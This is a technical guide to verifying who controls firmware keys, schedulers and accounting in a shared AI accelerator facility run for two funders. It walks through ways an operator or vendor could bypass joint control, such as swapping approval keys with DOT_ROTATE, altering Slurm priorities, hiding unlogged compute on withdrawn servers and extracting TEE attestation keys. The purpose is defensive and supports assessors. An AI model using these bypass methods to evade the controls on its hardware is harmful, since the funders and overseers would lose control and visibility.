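OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a different division of control between the owner and the chip maker. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root-of-trust chip. The chip's owner has separate keys for signing code, unlocking the chip and endorsing the next owner. Once the current owner has unlocked the chip, either that owner or the chip maker can endorse a new one. The chip maker can't unlock a locked chip, so it has no equivalent of DOT_OVERRIDE.

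The chip maker still has considerable power, because it signs the early start-up code that enforces these rules. If it signed a version that didn't enforce them, the owner's keys might offer little protection. But a change of owner leaves evidence. An unlocked chip reports that it is unlocked, and a new owner gets a new attestation identity, so B's verifier should detect the change.

A newer draft from OpenTitan has five ownership states and lets an owner limit what the unlock key can do. In the most open mode, the holder of that key can release the chip to anyone. In a stricter mode, the key can only prepare the chip for a change by the same owner, such as installing a new set of keys. The stricter mode would suit the funders, because someone who stole the unlock key couldn't use it to transfer the chip to another owner. The draft suggests keeping the main owner key offline and requiring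 several people to approve its use.

Caliptra, the open-source root of trust that NCC Group reviewed, requires two signatures on its own firmware, one from the vendor and one from the owner. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware file itself on a cold boot. Unless the surrounding chip supplies a stored hash of the right key, anyone with a vendor-signed file can add their own key and signature, and Caliptra will accept the file and treat them as the owner. If the chip supplies the hash, Caliptra refuses firmware signed with any other owner key.

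A verifier can tell these cases apart because, according to CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Specification v2.1*, Caliptra's measurements include the vendor's key, the owner's key and a value showing whether the owner key's hash came from the chip's fuses. B should check that value as well as the key. It should also find out which firmware the two signatures cover, because in Caliptra's older "passive" mode the rest of the chip checks its own firmware and Caliptra only records the measurements.

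Caliptra also has a version of Device Ownership Transfer. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* explains how a locked chip stores its owner keys in ordinary flash memory without trusting that memory. The chip computes an authentication code over the stored record, using a secret that depends on the individual chip and the number of fuses it has burned. Each lock or unlock burns another fuse, so an old record no longer matches, and nobody can restore a previous owner by copying it back.

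Its command table permits the vendor override only when a locked chip is in recovery mode because its ownership record is missing or damaged. The Open Compute Project's text does not include this condition. This condition may add little protection, because someone who can erase the flash memory can probably force the chip into recovery mode. In the reference version, the management controller also holds the vendor's private key for the override. If a facility copied that arrangement, an Operator in control of the management controller might be able to perform the override without asking the Vendor.

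### Whoever installs the first key

An uninitialised device has no owner, so DOT_INSTALL needs no signature, and the first party to install and lock its keys becomes the owner. Hillier and Zhang chose this model, called trust on first use, because authorising every transfer between a manufacturer and its customers would be a heavy burden in large data centres. They rely on attestation and recovery to deal with a hostile first owner.

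A thief who intercepts a crate and locks the accelerators with unknown keys is fairly easy to detect, since the funders can't install their own keys on arrival. An insider could be much harder to notice. Suppose a technician at the Operator installs the funders' genuine code authentication key and then locks the device with a locking key of the technician's own. The accelerator will accept firmware that the funders sign and reject everything else, so every ordinary test will pass. A year later, the technician can send DOT_ROTATE and take control of the device. To prevent this, the laboratory has to compare the hashes of both keys with the agreed hashes on the day of installation.

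Because volatile state is lost whenever the power goes off, some component has to send the key again at each start, and each time an attacker may send one first. If the Operator controls that component, it can choose the key, so B should record that the Operator can replace approval keys on its own. This arrangement suits a company that owns and checks its own machines better than a facility shared by two wary funders.

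Ownership could also begin at the factory. Palmer and colleagues prefer permanent keys from the manufacturer when security matters most. They also describe temporary transport keys, which only the manufacturer and the next recipient know. For 8,000 accelerators with a known buyer, the Vendor could install the funders' keys before shipping. This would move the risk to the factory, where the funders could send a witness.

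### Finding out what an accelerator supports

CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra* names AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the project's founding companies and lists accelerators among its target devices. That doesn't establish that any particular accelerator from these companies lets a customer install an owner key, because a chip maker can use Caliptra for identity and measurement without supplying the stored hash that makes the owner's signature effective.

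The project's roadmap includes owner authorisation from version 1.0, but adds the microcontroller that handles ownership transfer only in version 2.0, which it dates to April 2025. Since chips take years to design, many accelerators now in data centres probably predate version 2.0, though their makers may have built something similar themselves.

The funders should therefore ask for a written answer for each model and firmware version, and then test a spare device:

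1. Ask for a signed report of its ownership state and the hashes of its keys.
2. Install and lock a pair of test keys.
3. Offer it firmware that only the Vendor has signed. It should refuse.
4. Add the test owner's signature. It should now accept the firmware.
5. Try to replace the code authentication key without the locking key. This should fail.
6. Ask the Vendor to reset the device without the funders' help. If this works, the override is active.

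If the accelerator has no owner keys, the assessor records in the firmware row of the table that the Vendor can approve firmware by itself and the Operator can at most decline to install it. The assessor then repeats the questions for the network cards and the management controller.

### Who controls the example facility's firmware

Now suppose the accelerators do support Device Ownership Transfer, and the contract describes the following arrangement as joint control. Funders A and B have created a joint code authentication key, which can sign firmware only after both approve. The Operator installed the keys when the servers arrived and still holds the locking authorization key, and the vendor override is active.

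The Operator could get around it in four steps:

1. It creates a new key pair.
2. It signs the new public key with the locking key's private half and sends DOT_ROTATE to an accelerator.
3. The accelerator checks the signature and replaces the funders' joint key.
4. The Operator signs firmware with its new private key and installs it.

Neither funder takes part. Afterwards the Operator can reinstall the agreed firmware and use DOT_ROTATE again to restore the joint key, since this requires only the key's public half. A verifier that checks once a month may see the right key every time. The Vendor can also remove the joint key with DOT_OVERRIDE, but only if it can reach the device, for example through a remote maintenance account or when the device is in the Vendor's repair shop.

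If the accelerator doesn't also require the Vendor's signature, the Operator can run firmware it has written itself. If it does, the Operator can choose only among files that the Vendor has signed, though these may include old versions with known flaws. In Hillier and Zhang's design, each owner can set the lowest acceptable security version, which returns to the manufacturer's baseline when ownership changes. An Operator that unlocks an accelerator and claims it again could therefore lower a stricter minimum that the funders had set.

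Where the Vendor's signature is also necessary, the assessor should fill in the table like this:

| Power | Funder A | Funder B | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve firmware | With B and the Vendor | With A and the Vendor | With the Vendor, after replacing the joint key | Alone, after a reset |
| Replace the approval keys | None | None | Alone | Alone, if it can reach the device |

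The funders' signatures have an effect only while the Operator and the Vendor leave the joint key in place, so control of the firmware is not joint.

### Repairing the arrangement

The funders need to hold the locking key jointly and remove the Vendor's power to reset it. The specification has no command that swaps one locking key for another, so the Operator must first unlock each device and switch it off and on again. With the management network disconnected, the funders' laboratory then installs the joint code authentication key and locks it with a new joint locking key. If the Vendor offers the option, the laboratory switches off the override in the same step. It then checks the hashes of both keys in a signed report.

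In Caliptra's version, the chip stores a hash of the vendor's recovery key in fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* allows the integrator to leave those fuses blank, in which case the chip never accepts an override. Nobody can erase the fuses once they contain a hash, so the funders have to decide earlier and specify blank fuses before the Vendor makes the chips.

After the repair, the table changes considerably:

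| Power | Funder A | Funder B | Operator | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve firmware | With B and the Vendor | With A and the Vendor | None | With A and B |
| Replace the approval keys | With B | With A | None | None |

The Operator still installs the files, so it can delay an update. The Vendor can still refuse to sign one.

Without the override, losing keys can be expensive. If the funders lose only the locking key, the accelerators still accept firmware signed with the joint code authentication key, but nobody can replace that key if it leaks. If they lose both, the accelerators can never run new firmware, even to fix a serious flaw. Replacing all 8,000 would cost $240 million at $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues used.

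A damaged ownership record can cause similar trouble on a Caliptra chip. Without the override, the owner can restore the record only from a good backup, and needs a separate backup for each chip because the records differ. CHIPS Alliance advises owners to keep several backups, consider placing a copy of the locking key with a trusted party (escrow), and practise recovery. Fuses also limit how many times a chip can be locked and unlocked. The recommended minimum of 64 fuses allows 32 cycles, which should be plenty unless somebody with the locking key uses them up on purpose.

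Some funders may reasonably decide to keep the override. A reset erases the locking key, and the Vendor can't relock the device with the funders' key without its private half. B's verifier should therefore detect the change, unless the Vendor has also misused its power over the device's identity certificates. If the funders fear losing their keys more than they fear the Vendor, frequent checks may be better than a permanent ban on the override. B could then detect a reset but not prevent it, and the table should show that.

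### Choosing how many signatures to require

In a k-of-n signing scheme, n parties each have a key or a share of one, and any k of them can approve a decision. Blocking a decision takes n − k + 1 refusals, which leave fewer than k parties to approve it. In a 3-of-5 scheme, for example, three refusals leave only two possible signers.

| Scheme | Needed to approve | Needed to block | Lost keys it can survive |
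|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

With a 2-of-2 scheme, A and B each have a veto, but if either key is lost, they can no longer sign. A 2-of-3 scheme still works after one key is lost, but B has no veto because A and the third keyholder can sign without B. The same would be true if the scheme were used to approve jobs. Giving the third key to a neutral trustee instead of the Operator helps only as long as the trustee doesn't side with A.

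Suppose each key has a 2% chance of being lost during the facility's life, independently of the others. The 2-of-2 scheme then has about a 4% chance of failing, because losing either key is enough. The 2-of-3 scheme fails only if at least two keys are lost:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

The ranking reverses for theft, where 2-of-2 is safer. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen, a thief gets enough keys to sign in 0.04% of cases under 2-of-2 and in 0.12% under 2-of-3.

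Funders A and B can each keep a veto and still protect themselves against losing a key. Each funder splits its own key into three shares and gives them to three of its officials, any two of whom can use the key together. If each share has the same 2% chance of loss as an undivided key, the chance that at least one funder can no longer sign is about 0.24%, compared with 4% without the split. For a joint locking key that nobody can reset, this is probably the best of these arrangements.

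It also matters where the rule is enforced. A device can store several public keys and count the signatures itself, as in Palmer and colleagues' suggested extension. Alternatively, the parties can use a threshold signature, in which their shares together produce one ordinary signature, or a signing service that waits for both approvals. Hillier and Zhang expect a signing service to handle agreements among several parties. With a threshold signature or a signing service, the accelerator stores only one public key, and its report looks the same whether two governments or one engineer approved the file.

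### Who has the private key

Attestation can establish that accelerator 3 accepts firmware signed with the private key matching a particular public key, but not who has that private key. Even if the funders printed the public key in their contract, an employee of the Operator could have created the key pair and kept a copy of the private key. If A and B sign a new random number, their signatures show that they can use the key today, but not that nobody else can.

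Witnessed key generation deals with part of this problem. Representatives of A, B and the laboratory meet in person, with new equipment they have inspected. Each funder creates its own key or share, so the complete private key never exists in one place. The witnesses record the public key's hash, seal any backups and sign a report. The laboratory later compares that hash with the one the accelerators attest. The comparison links the key in the machines to the meeting, but the witnesses could still miss a hidden copy, for example if somebody tampered with the equipment beforehand.

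A hardware security module (HSM) makes private keys harder to copy because it is a tamper-resistant device that creates and uses them without revealing them. Palmer and colleagues describe an IBM model that is initialised after the factory has sealed it in an enclosure that responds to tampering. They write that a device with tamper protection can report its identity, configuration, owners and manufacturer. If an HSM can also sign a statement about an individual key, B should ask for one showing that the HSM created the key itself, that nobody can export it, and how many approvals each signature needs. B then relies on the HSM's manufacturer, so it would be sensible for the funders to use modules from different companies.

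The assessor should check the HSM's settings as closely as the accelerator's. If one administrator can change the rule from two approvals to one, that administrator can get around joint control. Anyone allowed to clone the HSM for backup can also copy its keys, so the assessor should find every clone.

An HSM's usage records can expose some misuse of the code authentication key. Suppose the HSM's counter shows 14 signatures with the key, but the funders approved only 12 firmware files. The assessor should ask what the other two signatures covered. The count would miss signatures made with a copy of the key outside the HSM, so the laboratory should also check the machines for firmware that isn't among the approved files.

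None of this prevents coercion. Country A's government might order B's local staff to approve a file, or seize an HSM on its territory along with the cards that unlock it. The signature would still be valid and the HSM's report accurate. Keeping B's HSM and a majority of its key holders outside country A would make this harder, though B's own government could still apply pressure.

Delegation can transfer the power to change firmware without any threat or theft. If B's officials get tired of late-night requests, they might let the signing service approve anything the Operator submits. B's key is still in B's HSM, but the Operator decides how to use it. The assessor should interview the people who approve updates, look at how long they spend on each request, and ask for examples of files they refused. If they have approved 40 updates in a row, each within seconds of the Operator's request,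 the entry "with B" correctly records who holds the key, but the Operator probably decides what gets signed.

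## Finding out who controls the scheduler

Suppose the funders have repaired the key arrangement, so that nobody can change an accelerator's firmware without both of them. The Operator could still keep B's jobs waiting for weeks, because the scheduler, not the firmware, determines whose work a server runs. The assessor now has to find out who can change the scheduler's decisions.

### What a scheduler decides

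Slurm and Kubernetes are especially common schedulers. According to NVIDIA, Slurm, an open-source program, runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers. Kubernetes runs software in containers, which package a program with the files it needs, and starts them in groups called pods. Suppose B submits a training run that needs 1,600 accelerators, or 200 servers. The scheduler makes five decisions about it.

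| Decision | Question about B's job | How someone could use it against B |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this user submit work at all? | Delete the user's account |
| Quota | Would the job take B over a limit? | Lower the limit |
| Priority | Where does the job stand in the queue? | Raise A's jobs above it |
| Preemption | May another job stop this one and take its servers? | Let A's jobs interrupt B's |
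| Placement | Which servers does the job get? | Send it to slow or badly connected ones |

Preemption can destroy much of B's work without leaving an obvious gap in B's account. According to *Preemption*, by Slurm's developer SchedMD, Slurm can cancel the interrupted job, requeue it or suspend it, and the default warning time is zero. If Slurm cancels B's run five hours after the run last saved its progress, B loses 8,000 accelerator-hours of results, and the usage log still charges those hours to B.

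Slurm calculates priority by adding up several factors, each with a weight. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin* gives the full formula, which in shortened form is:

priority = (fair-share weight × fair-share factor) + (age weight × age factor) + other factors − nice value

The fair-share factor is higher for a group that has used less than its share, and the age factor grows while a job waits. Suppose the fair-share weight is 10,000 and the age weight is 1,000. Group B has used less than its share, so its fair-share factor is 0.6, and group A's is 0.3. If both groups' jobs have an age factor of 0.5, B's job scores 6,500 (10,000 × 0.6 + 1,000 × 0.5) and A's scores 3,500. An administrator then gives A's job a "nice" value of −4,000, which raises its score to 7,500 and puts it ahead of B's. Only privileged users can set a negative nice value.

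Slurm first evaluates jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with reservations, then jobs in higher-tier partitions (groups of servers with their own rules). It compares scores only among jobs that are equal on all three, so a job with a high score can still wait behind one with a lower score.

Entering fair-share values of 60 and 40 in the database affects the order of the queue but doesn't reserve 40% of the machines for B. Slurm also gradually discounts past usage, with a default half-life of seven days. If A takes 100,000 extra accelerator-hours in one week, the scheduler counts only 6,250 of them four weeks later. The funders can switch off this decay, set hard limits and reset the totals each month, which fits a contract written in monthly hours. SchedMD generally advises against this setup because the machines may stand idle once everyone has reached their limits.

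The funders should also check what Slurm counts. By default it counts processor time, so a job that uses all eight accelerators in a server but only a few processor cores looks small. They need to add a billing weight for accelerators.

### Why the program file is not enough

Suppose B's verifier confirms that the controller, the server that runs Slurm's central program, started the agreed version of that program. The Operator can still change the two funders' shares with one command, like the one that sets a team's share to 40 in AWS's *Fair-share, QoS, Priority & Preemption*. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* explains that such changes go straight to the running programs and take effect instantly. The command doesn't alter the program file, so the file's measurement stays the same.

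A setting can also look right but have no effect. Slurm does not enforce the limits in its database unless an administrator turns enforcement on. A contract annex could therefore list B's quotas exactly as they appear in the database while A's users ignore them. AWS notes in a tutorial that a cluster can record every job and still have no sharing rules, in which case whoever submits first gets the resources.

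The assessor should check each of these:

| What can change | What someone could do with it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and plug-ins | Add code that favours one funder | Measure each file before it loads |
| Configuration files and scripts | Move A's jobs to a higher tier | Require both funders' signatures, and measure the files at every reload |
| Accounting database | Change shares, quotas or past usage | Log every change, and compare a signed daily export with the agreed values |
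| Administrator accounts | Create an extra administrator | Export the list daily, and alert both funders to additions |
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | Act as an administrator from another machine | Replace them often, and log each use |
| List of servers and their labels | Steer jobs, or remove servers from the cluster | Compare the list with the custody file |

The daily export should contain only the shares, limits and roles, which ought to stay the same until the funders approve a change. Hashing the whole database wouldn't help, because the database changes whenever a job starts or ends.

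Configuration files are easier to measure, but measuring them once at start-up is not enough. Debian's copy of the Slurm manual lists three ways to load a changed file, two of which don't require a restart. SchedMD also describes some set-ups in which the controller sends every server its configuration and the scripts that run before and after jobs, so someone who can edit those files on one machine can affect all 1,000 servers.

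Slurm has its own check for configuration mistakes, which compares a hash of each server's configuration with the controller's. On a users' mailing list, Bruzzo (2025) reported a mismatch and traced it to an installation system that had put a blank configuration file on some servers. The check won't detect a change if the Operator makes it to the file on every server and the controller, because the hashes will still match. In *Ticket 15143*, Yann (2022) asked SchedMD which files the check covered and was told that it covered only the main one, slurm.conf.

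On Kubernetes, an attested scheduler might not be the program that placed a job. Kubernetes' *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction* explains that a cluster can run several schedulers, and that a user can name a server directly when creating a pod. The assessor therefore has to check who may create pods and under what conditions. Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption* warns that a malicious user could create pods at the highest priority and push out other users' pods, unless an administrator sets quotas to prevent it.

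### Who the administrators are

Slurm has three privileged roles, and their names are a poor guide to their powers. SchedMD's *User Permissions* describes them as follows:

- A Coordinator manages one account. A coordinator for B could add B's users, cancel their jobs and divide B's quota among them, but could not raise limits above those of the parent account.
- A Slurm "Operator" (a role that has nothing to do with the company in the example) can change any entry in the database, including quotas, and can appoint more Operators.
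- An Admin can also change anything on the controller.

Giving the company's technicians the Slurm Operator role so they can reserve servers for maintenance would also let them change B's quota. The assessor should ask for a list of the people in each role and of everyone who can log in to the controller or knows the database password, since these people may be able to change quotas without a Slurm role.

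These boundaries depend on the software working correctly. Wickberg, SchedMD's chief technology officer, announced a fix for a flaw that let a Coordinator promote a user to Administrator. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-43904* (2026) rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 4.2 out of 10. The flaw would deserve a higher rating in this facility, because A's coordinator could have used it to take control of B's share. B should ask which version the controller runs and whether anyone was made an Administrator before the fix.

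Similarly, in Kubernetes, members of a group called system:masters bypass every permission check. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* notes that deleting their assigned roles does not remove this power. They also bypass any outside service the cluster uses to authorise requests, so if the funders built their joint approval as such a service, a single member of the group could bypass it.

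The Vendor column should be rechecked if the accelerators are NVIDIA's. Evertiq's *NVIDIA acquires Slurm developer SchedMD* (2025) reports that NVIDIA has bought SchedMD and promised to keep Slurm open-source and vendor-neutral. Owning the developer gives NVIDIA influence over future versions but no access to a running cluster, though a support contract that includes remote login would allow that access. Because the code is open, the funders can build and keep a version they have reviewed.

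### Jobs only for machines that pass

In the system Google Cloud describes, the scheduler challenges a machine just before giving it work. If the machine passes, it receives the job, the user's data and short-lived credentials for reaching other services. If it fails, it gets no customer work, and a repair system tries to reinstall its software. Most failures come from faulty software updates, so a failed check on server 417 would be a reason to investigate but only weak evidence of an attack.

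Short-lived credentials make the rule harder to evade. If they last an hour, a server that passes attestation at noon and fails at one o'clock can't renew them, even if somebody has altered the scheduler and it keeps sending the server jobs.

The assessor mainly needs to know who could change this rule. The holder of the policy-signing key could, but there are easier ways. Someone with permission to assign software to machines could choose an altered hypervisor, and the control plane would then sign a policy that expects it. An administrator of the scheduler could remove the check, and whoever runs the credential service could issue credentials without checking. In Google's system, all these people work for Google. If the Operator copied the system unchanged, it could change the rule alone in several ways.

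The rule also applies only to machines. It keeps jobs off server 417 while the server runs altered software, but it doesn't stop A's jobs from taking every server that passes.

### Confidential containers and key brokers

B can gain some power of its own by encrypting its work and controlling the key. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* gives a reference design for this, based on confidential containers. Each pod runs in its own small virtual machine, inside a trusted execution environment. A key broker, a service outside that machine, holds the decryption keys. For B's model, the process would work like this:

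1. B stores the encrypted model at the facility and gives the key to the broker.
2. Kubernetes starts the pod in a protected virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine attests to the broker, which applies its release policy to the result.
4. If the policy allows it, the broker sends the key into protected memory, and the job decrypts the model.

The party that sets the release policy controls whether the protected job can start. If the Operator runs the broker, it can approve an altered virtual machine and give it B's key. If B runs the broker on its own premises, the Operator can't start the job in a form that B rejects, but B still needs the Operator to start it.

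Finding out who controls a broker requires checking several policies. Confidential Containers' *Policies* describes one policy for judging the hardware evidence and another for releasing secrets, both set at the broker's end. A third policy, inside the virtual machine, limits which requests the machine accepts from the host. NVIDIA's *Attestation* warns that attestation should cover this third policy too. If the policy let the Operator's host run commands inside B's pod, the correct software could start, receive the key and then reveal the model.

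The assessor can start with the broker's configuration file. In Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator*, a sample file for the open-source broker Trustee specifies an administrator's public key, a folder of policies and a file of reference values. The assessor should find out who has the matching private key and who can write to that folder and file. The sample also turns on three options whose names begin with "insecure", which may be fine in a test but would need an explanation in the funders' facility.

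The broker's own software needs the same care. NVIDIA's guide covers only a test installation and leaves production deployment to the customer. According to the guide, the installation file for one Trustee release fetches whatever version currently carries the label "latest", unless the person installing it replaces three lines. Whoever controls that label could change the program that protects B's keys, so B should specify exact hashes instead.

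According to Confidential Containers, the broker usually acts for the party that owns the workload or the data. That protects B's jobs but gives B no say over A's, which use A's broker or no encryption. If each funder wants a veto over the use of a jointly owned model, they can split its key between two brokers, one run by each, so that a job needs both parts.

NVIDIA lists what its design does not cover:

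- The operator of the infrastructure can refuse to schedule a job, or terminate it.
- The approved program can have flaws of its own.
- Applications have to secure their own network connections and storage.
- The protection depends on hardware isolation and does not extend to software-only methods.

The first exclusion, denial of service, matters most for control because the Operator could cancel B's job every night without breaking any encryption, and all of B's attestation checks would still pass. The broker gives B some evidence of cancellations, since a cancelled job has to request its key again when it restarts. If a job that should have started once made 30 key requests in a month, B would have a good reason to ask for the scheduler's records.

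### A design for joint control

Slurm's Admin role lets one person change anything on the controller, so a separate program in front of the controller has to enforce two-party approval. The funders could install a small program, here called the gate, that holds the only everyday Admin credentials and accepts a request only if it has the signatures required for that request. They would also switch off ordinary remote logins to the controller and keep the database password only on the machines that need it.

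| Action | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Change shares, quotas, priority weights or preemption rules | A and B |
| Install a new version of the scheduler or the gate | A and B |
| Create an administrator | A and B |
| Add a user to one funder's account | That funder |
| Cancel a job | The funder that submitted it |
| Take a faulty server out of service | The Operator, up to 20 servers at a time |

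As a compromise, the last row lets the Operator withdraw up to 20 servers on its own but requires both funders' approval for more. The facility would hardly run if technicians had to wait for two governments before replacing a fan, but an Operator that could withdraw any number of servers could shut B out.

Suppose the Operator wants to let urgent jobs interrupt ordinary ones. It writes the new settings to a file, and each funder tests them on a copy of the scheduler and signs the file's hash. The signatures also cover a version number, so nobody can bring back an old policy. The gate checks both signatures, loads the file and records the change. Each funder's verifier then compares the settings in use with the approved file.

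Both verifiers also have to check the machines that run the controller, the database and the gate. If either verifier reports a mismatch, the credential service stops renewing credentials for new jobs. Running jobs can finish, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

The gate and the scheduler write to an append-only log, and each funder receives every entry as it is written. Each entry contains the hash of the one before. If the Operator later rewrote entry 5,012, its hash and those of all later entries would no longer match the funders' copies. As with the firmware log, the funders should compare their latest hashes, and for this log they should do so every day.

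A log can't show an event that nobody entered in it. The gate should therefore write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens, so that B can distinguish a period with no activity from an interrupted log. The log still won't show work that never passed through the scheduler.

### Powers outside the scheduler

The Operator's staff no longer need to touch the scheduler if they can get the same result some other way.

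| Power | What its holder can still do | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Management controllers | Switch off B's servers, or start other software on them and run jobs by hand | Joint approval for remote control of more than a few servers, and frequent attestation |
| Network | Cut B's servers off from each other, or slow their connections | Signed switch settings, and speed tests that B runs inside its own jobs |
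| Storage | Delay, delete or replace B's data and saved progress | Encryption, signed checkpoints and copies elsewhere |
| Electricity and cooling | Stop everything | Separate meters, and penalties in the contract |
| Emergency access | Bypass the gate completely | Sealed credentials that expire, with immediate alerts |

Most of these measures detect interference or make it harder, but don't prevent it. Signatures can't keep someone who controls the power from stopping B's work. A better design can still prevent some silent changes. For example, if somebody replaces B's saved progress with a file from last week, a signature and a sequence number on each checkpoint let the job reject the old file.

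Unlogged work is hard to prevent. Suppose the Operator removes 25 servers from the cluster and uses their management controllers to start an ordinary operating system on them. The servers fail attestation and can't get B's keys, but they can still run A's unencrypted jobs, which don't need those keys and don't pass through the gate.

Emergency access needs its own rules. If a coolant leak threatens a row of racks at 03:00, a technician must be able to stop jobs without waiting for approval from officials in two capitals. The funders could seal a credential that works for four hours and can stop jobs but not start them. Opening the seal would alert both funders. Afterwards, their verifiers would treat the controller as unapproved until it had restarted and passed a new check.

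A second, stronger credential may be needed in case the gate fails, and each funder could hold half of it. On Kubernetes, the assessor should look especially for an old certificate in the system:masters group, perhaps left in a safe since the cluster was built, because it would bypass all of these controls.

With the design in place, the row for deciding which jobs run reads "with B" for A and "with A" for B. The Operator's entry needs two parts because it can block any job and can also run jobs without A or B on servers it takes out of the cluster, until somebody notices. Whether somebody notices depends largely on the monthly accounts.

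### Reconciling a month of accelerator-hours

In a 30-day month, 8,000 accelerators provide 8,000 × 720 = 5.76 million accelerator-hours. The funders compare each side's share with the log:

| | Due | Logged | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A (60%) | 3.456 million | 3.30 million | 0.156 million |
| Funder B (40%) | 2.304 million | 1.90 million | 0.404 million |
| Total | 5.76 million | 5.20 million | 0.56 million |

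The log leaves 0.56 million accelerator-hours, or 9.7%, unexplained, which is equivalent to 778 accelerators running all month. Some of that will be idle time and repairs, and the assessor has to find out whether any of it was unlogged work.

Slurm's reporting tool gives a first breakdown of usage. It counts processor time by default, so the assessor must specify accelerators. SchedMD's *sreport* defines the categories in the next table, and the figures are invented for the example.

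| Category | Meaning | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Down | The server was marked as broken or fully withdrawn from service | 150,000 |
| Planned down | Maintenance, or deliberately powered down | 60,000 |
| Planned | Free, while waiting jobs could not start because of their size or time limits | 50,000 |
| Idle | Free, with none of the other categories applying | 156,000 |
| Not in the report | The server was not part of the cluster | 144,000 |
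| Total | | 560,000 |

The fifth row is the assessor's own addition. Slurm counts a server only while it belongs to the cluster, so removing 25 servers for the whole month cuts its total by 25 × 8 × 720 = 144,000 accelerator-hours. Slurm would then report that jobs used 92.6% of the available time, when the true figure is 90.3%. The assessor should always start from the number of accelerators in the custody file.

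Each category needs evidence from outside the scheduler, because an administrator can label a working server "down" and run jobs on it by hand. For repairs, the assessor looks for a change record, the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and a failed test before the repair. If server 417 was "down" for 12 days to get a new network card but still has the old one, the explanation is false. Maintenance should match a notice the funders received beforehand.

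Measuring electricity use is the best way to check whether accelerators logged as idle were really idle. Suppose an accelerator draws 700 watts when busy and 100 watts when idle. If the accelerators were actually busy for all 156,000 hours logged as idle, the facility would use about 94 megawatt-hours more than the log indicates. That is less than 3% of what the accelerators used for logged work, and a meter for the whole building might not reveal it, since jobs vary in how much power they draw. A meter on each server would reveal it, because a server's eight accelerators together draw 5.6 kilowatts when busy and only 0.8 when idle. Slurm can also report energy use, but the funders need meters whose readings the Operator can't edit.

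Network and storage records help show what a busy server was doing. A technician's two-hour stress test after a repair uses a lot of power but should send little data elsewhere. Twenty-five servers that exchange heavy traffic for three weeks and save large files are probably training a model. The assessor should also send attestation challenges to the servers missing from the report, and visit the hall. If those servers are switched off and dusty, the Operator may simply have forgotten to report a fault.

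Missing records can also have an innocent cause. If the accounting database is unreachable for long enough, Slurm's queue of waiting records fills up and Slurm starts dropping records. Jobs from those hours would be missing from the accounting records, but their users should have the results, and the controller's own log should show the outage. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for a setting that stores no job records at all.

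The 5.20 million logged hours need checking as well. Slurm counts reserved servers as allocated even when they are idle, and divides the idle time evenly among the accounts with access. A reservation open to both funders could therefore charge B for half of the idle time. Past figures can also change. SchedMD describes a command that corrects the end times of jobs the database wrongly lists as running, after which Slurm recalculates past usage. B should keep its own record of every job it submits and compare the totals. If B's record shows 1.82 million hours and the log shows 1.90 million, the log has charged B for 80,000 hours that B can't account for.

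Even if every missing hour turns out to be idle time or repairs, B received less than its share. A 60:40 division of the 5.20 million logged hours would have given B 2.08 million, which is 180,000 more than it received. B may have submitted too little work. But if its jobs were waiting in the queue while A's ran, the assessor should check the priority settings for those hours and who changed them.

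## When one party holds the machines or distrusts the chip maker

Trusted execution environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). This makes them look well suited to a shared facility, but the separation depends on nobody opening the server and tampering with it. A cloud customer can usually accept that condition, because a cloud company could lose a lot of business by attacking its own hardware. In the example facility, the Operator's technicians can open server 417 whenever they like, and Funder B may suspect that they would do so if Funder A's government asked.

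*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential virtual machines, states that customers have to trust whoever hosts the hardware not to attack it physically, while distrusting whoever runs the hypervisor. In today's clouds, the same company typically does both.

The chip maker is a separate worry because it certifies the keys that sign the evidence and may have to obey the government of one of the funders.

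### Four ways to pass a check falsely

| Failure | What has happened | Why B's verifier reports a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted key | Someone has copied the private signing key out of a genuine processor | The signature is valid, whatever the report claims |
| Borrowed machine | A genuine, clean machine somewhere else answers B's challenge | The evidence is true, but of the other machine |
| Undeclared hardware | Machines that are on nobody's list do the work | B never challenges them |
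| False certificate | The manufacturer has certified a key for a device that doesn't exist or isn't genuine | The certificates lead back to the right root |

These failures need different remedies. Checking processors against an approved list would expose most borrowed machines, but not a key extracted from a listed processor. Inspectors who visit the hall might find undeclared hardware, but they wouldn't detect a false certificate.

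Undeclared work doesn't even need a separate machine. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that a hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine beside the approved one, and the approved one's evidence would not mention it. Gloria Z also estimates how much a small gap could matter. If 1% of 10,000 accelerators escaped the accounts, they could perform 10^24 operations, a limit suggested in one draft treaty, in about 100 days. In the example facility, 1% is 80 accelerators. At the same speed of 10^15 operations per second each, they would need about 145 days:

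10^24 ÷ (80 × 10^15) = 12.5 million seconds

The monthly accounts in the last section left 9.7% of the accelerator-hours to be explained, so a 1% gap could easily be mistaken for idle time.

### What researchers broke in 2025 and 2026

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports a physical attack on server processors that costs less than $1,000 with second-hand equipment and is within the reach of hobbyists. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date, and could then sign reports about software that had never run under any protection. On AMD's Zen 5 servers, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

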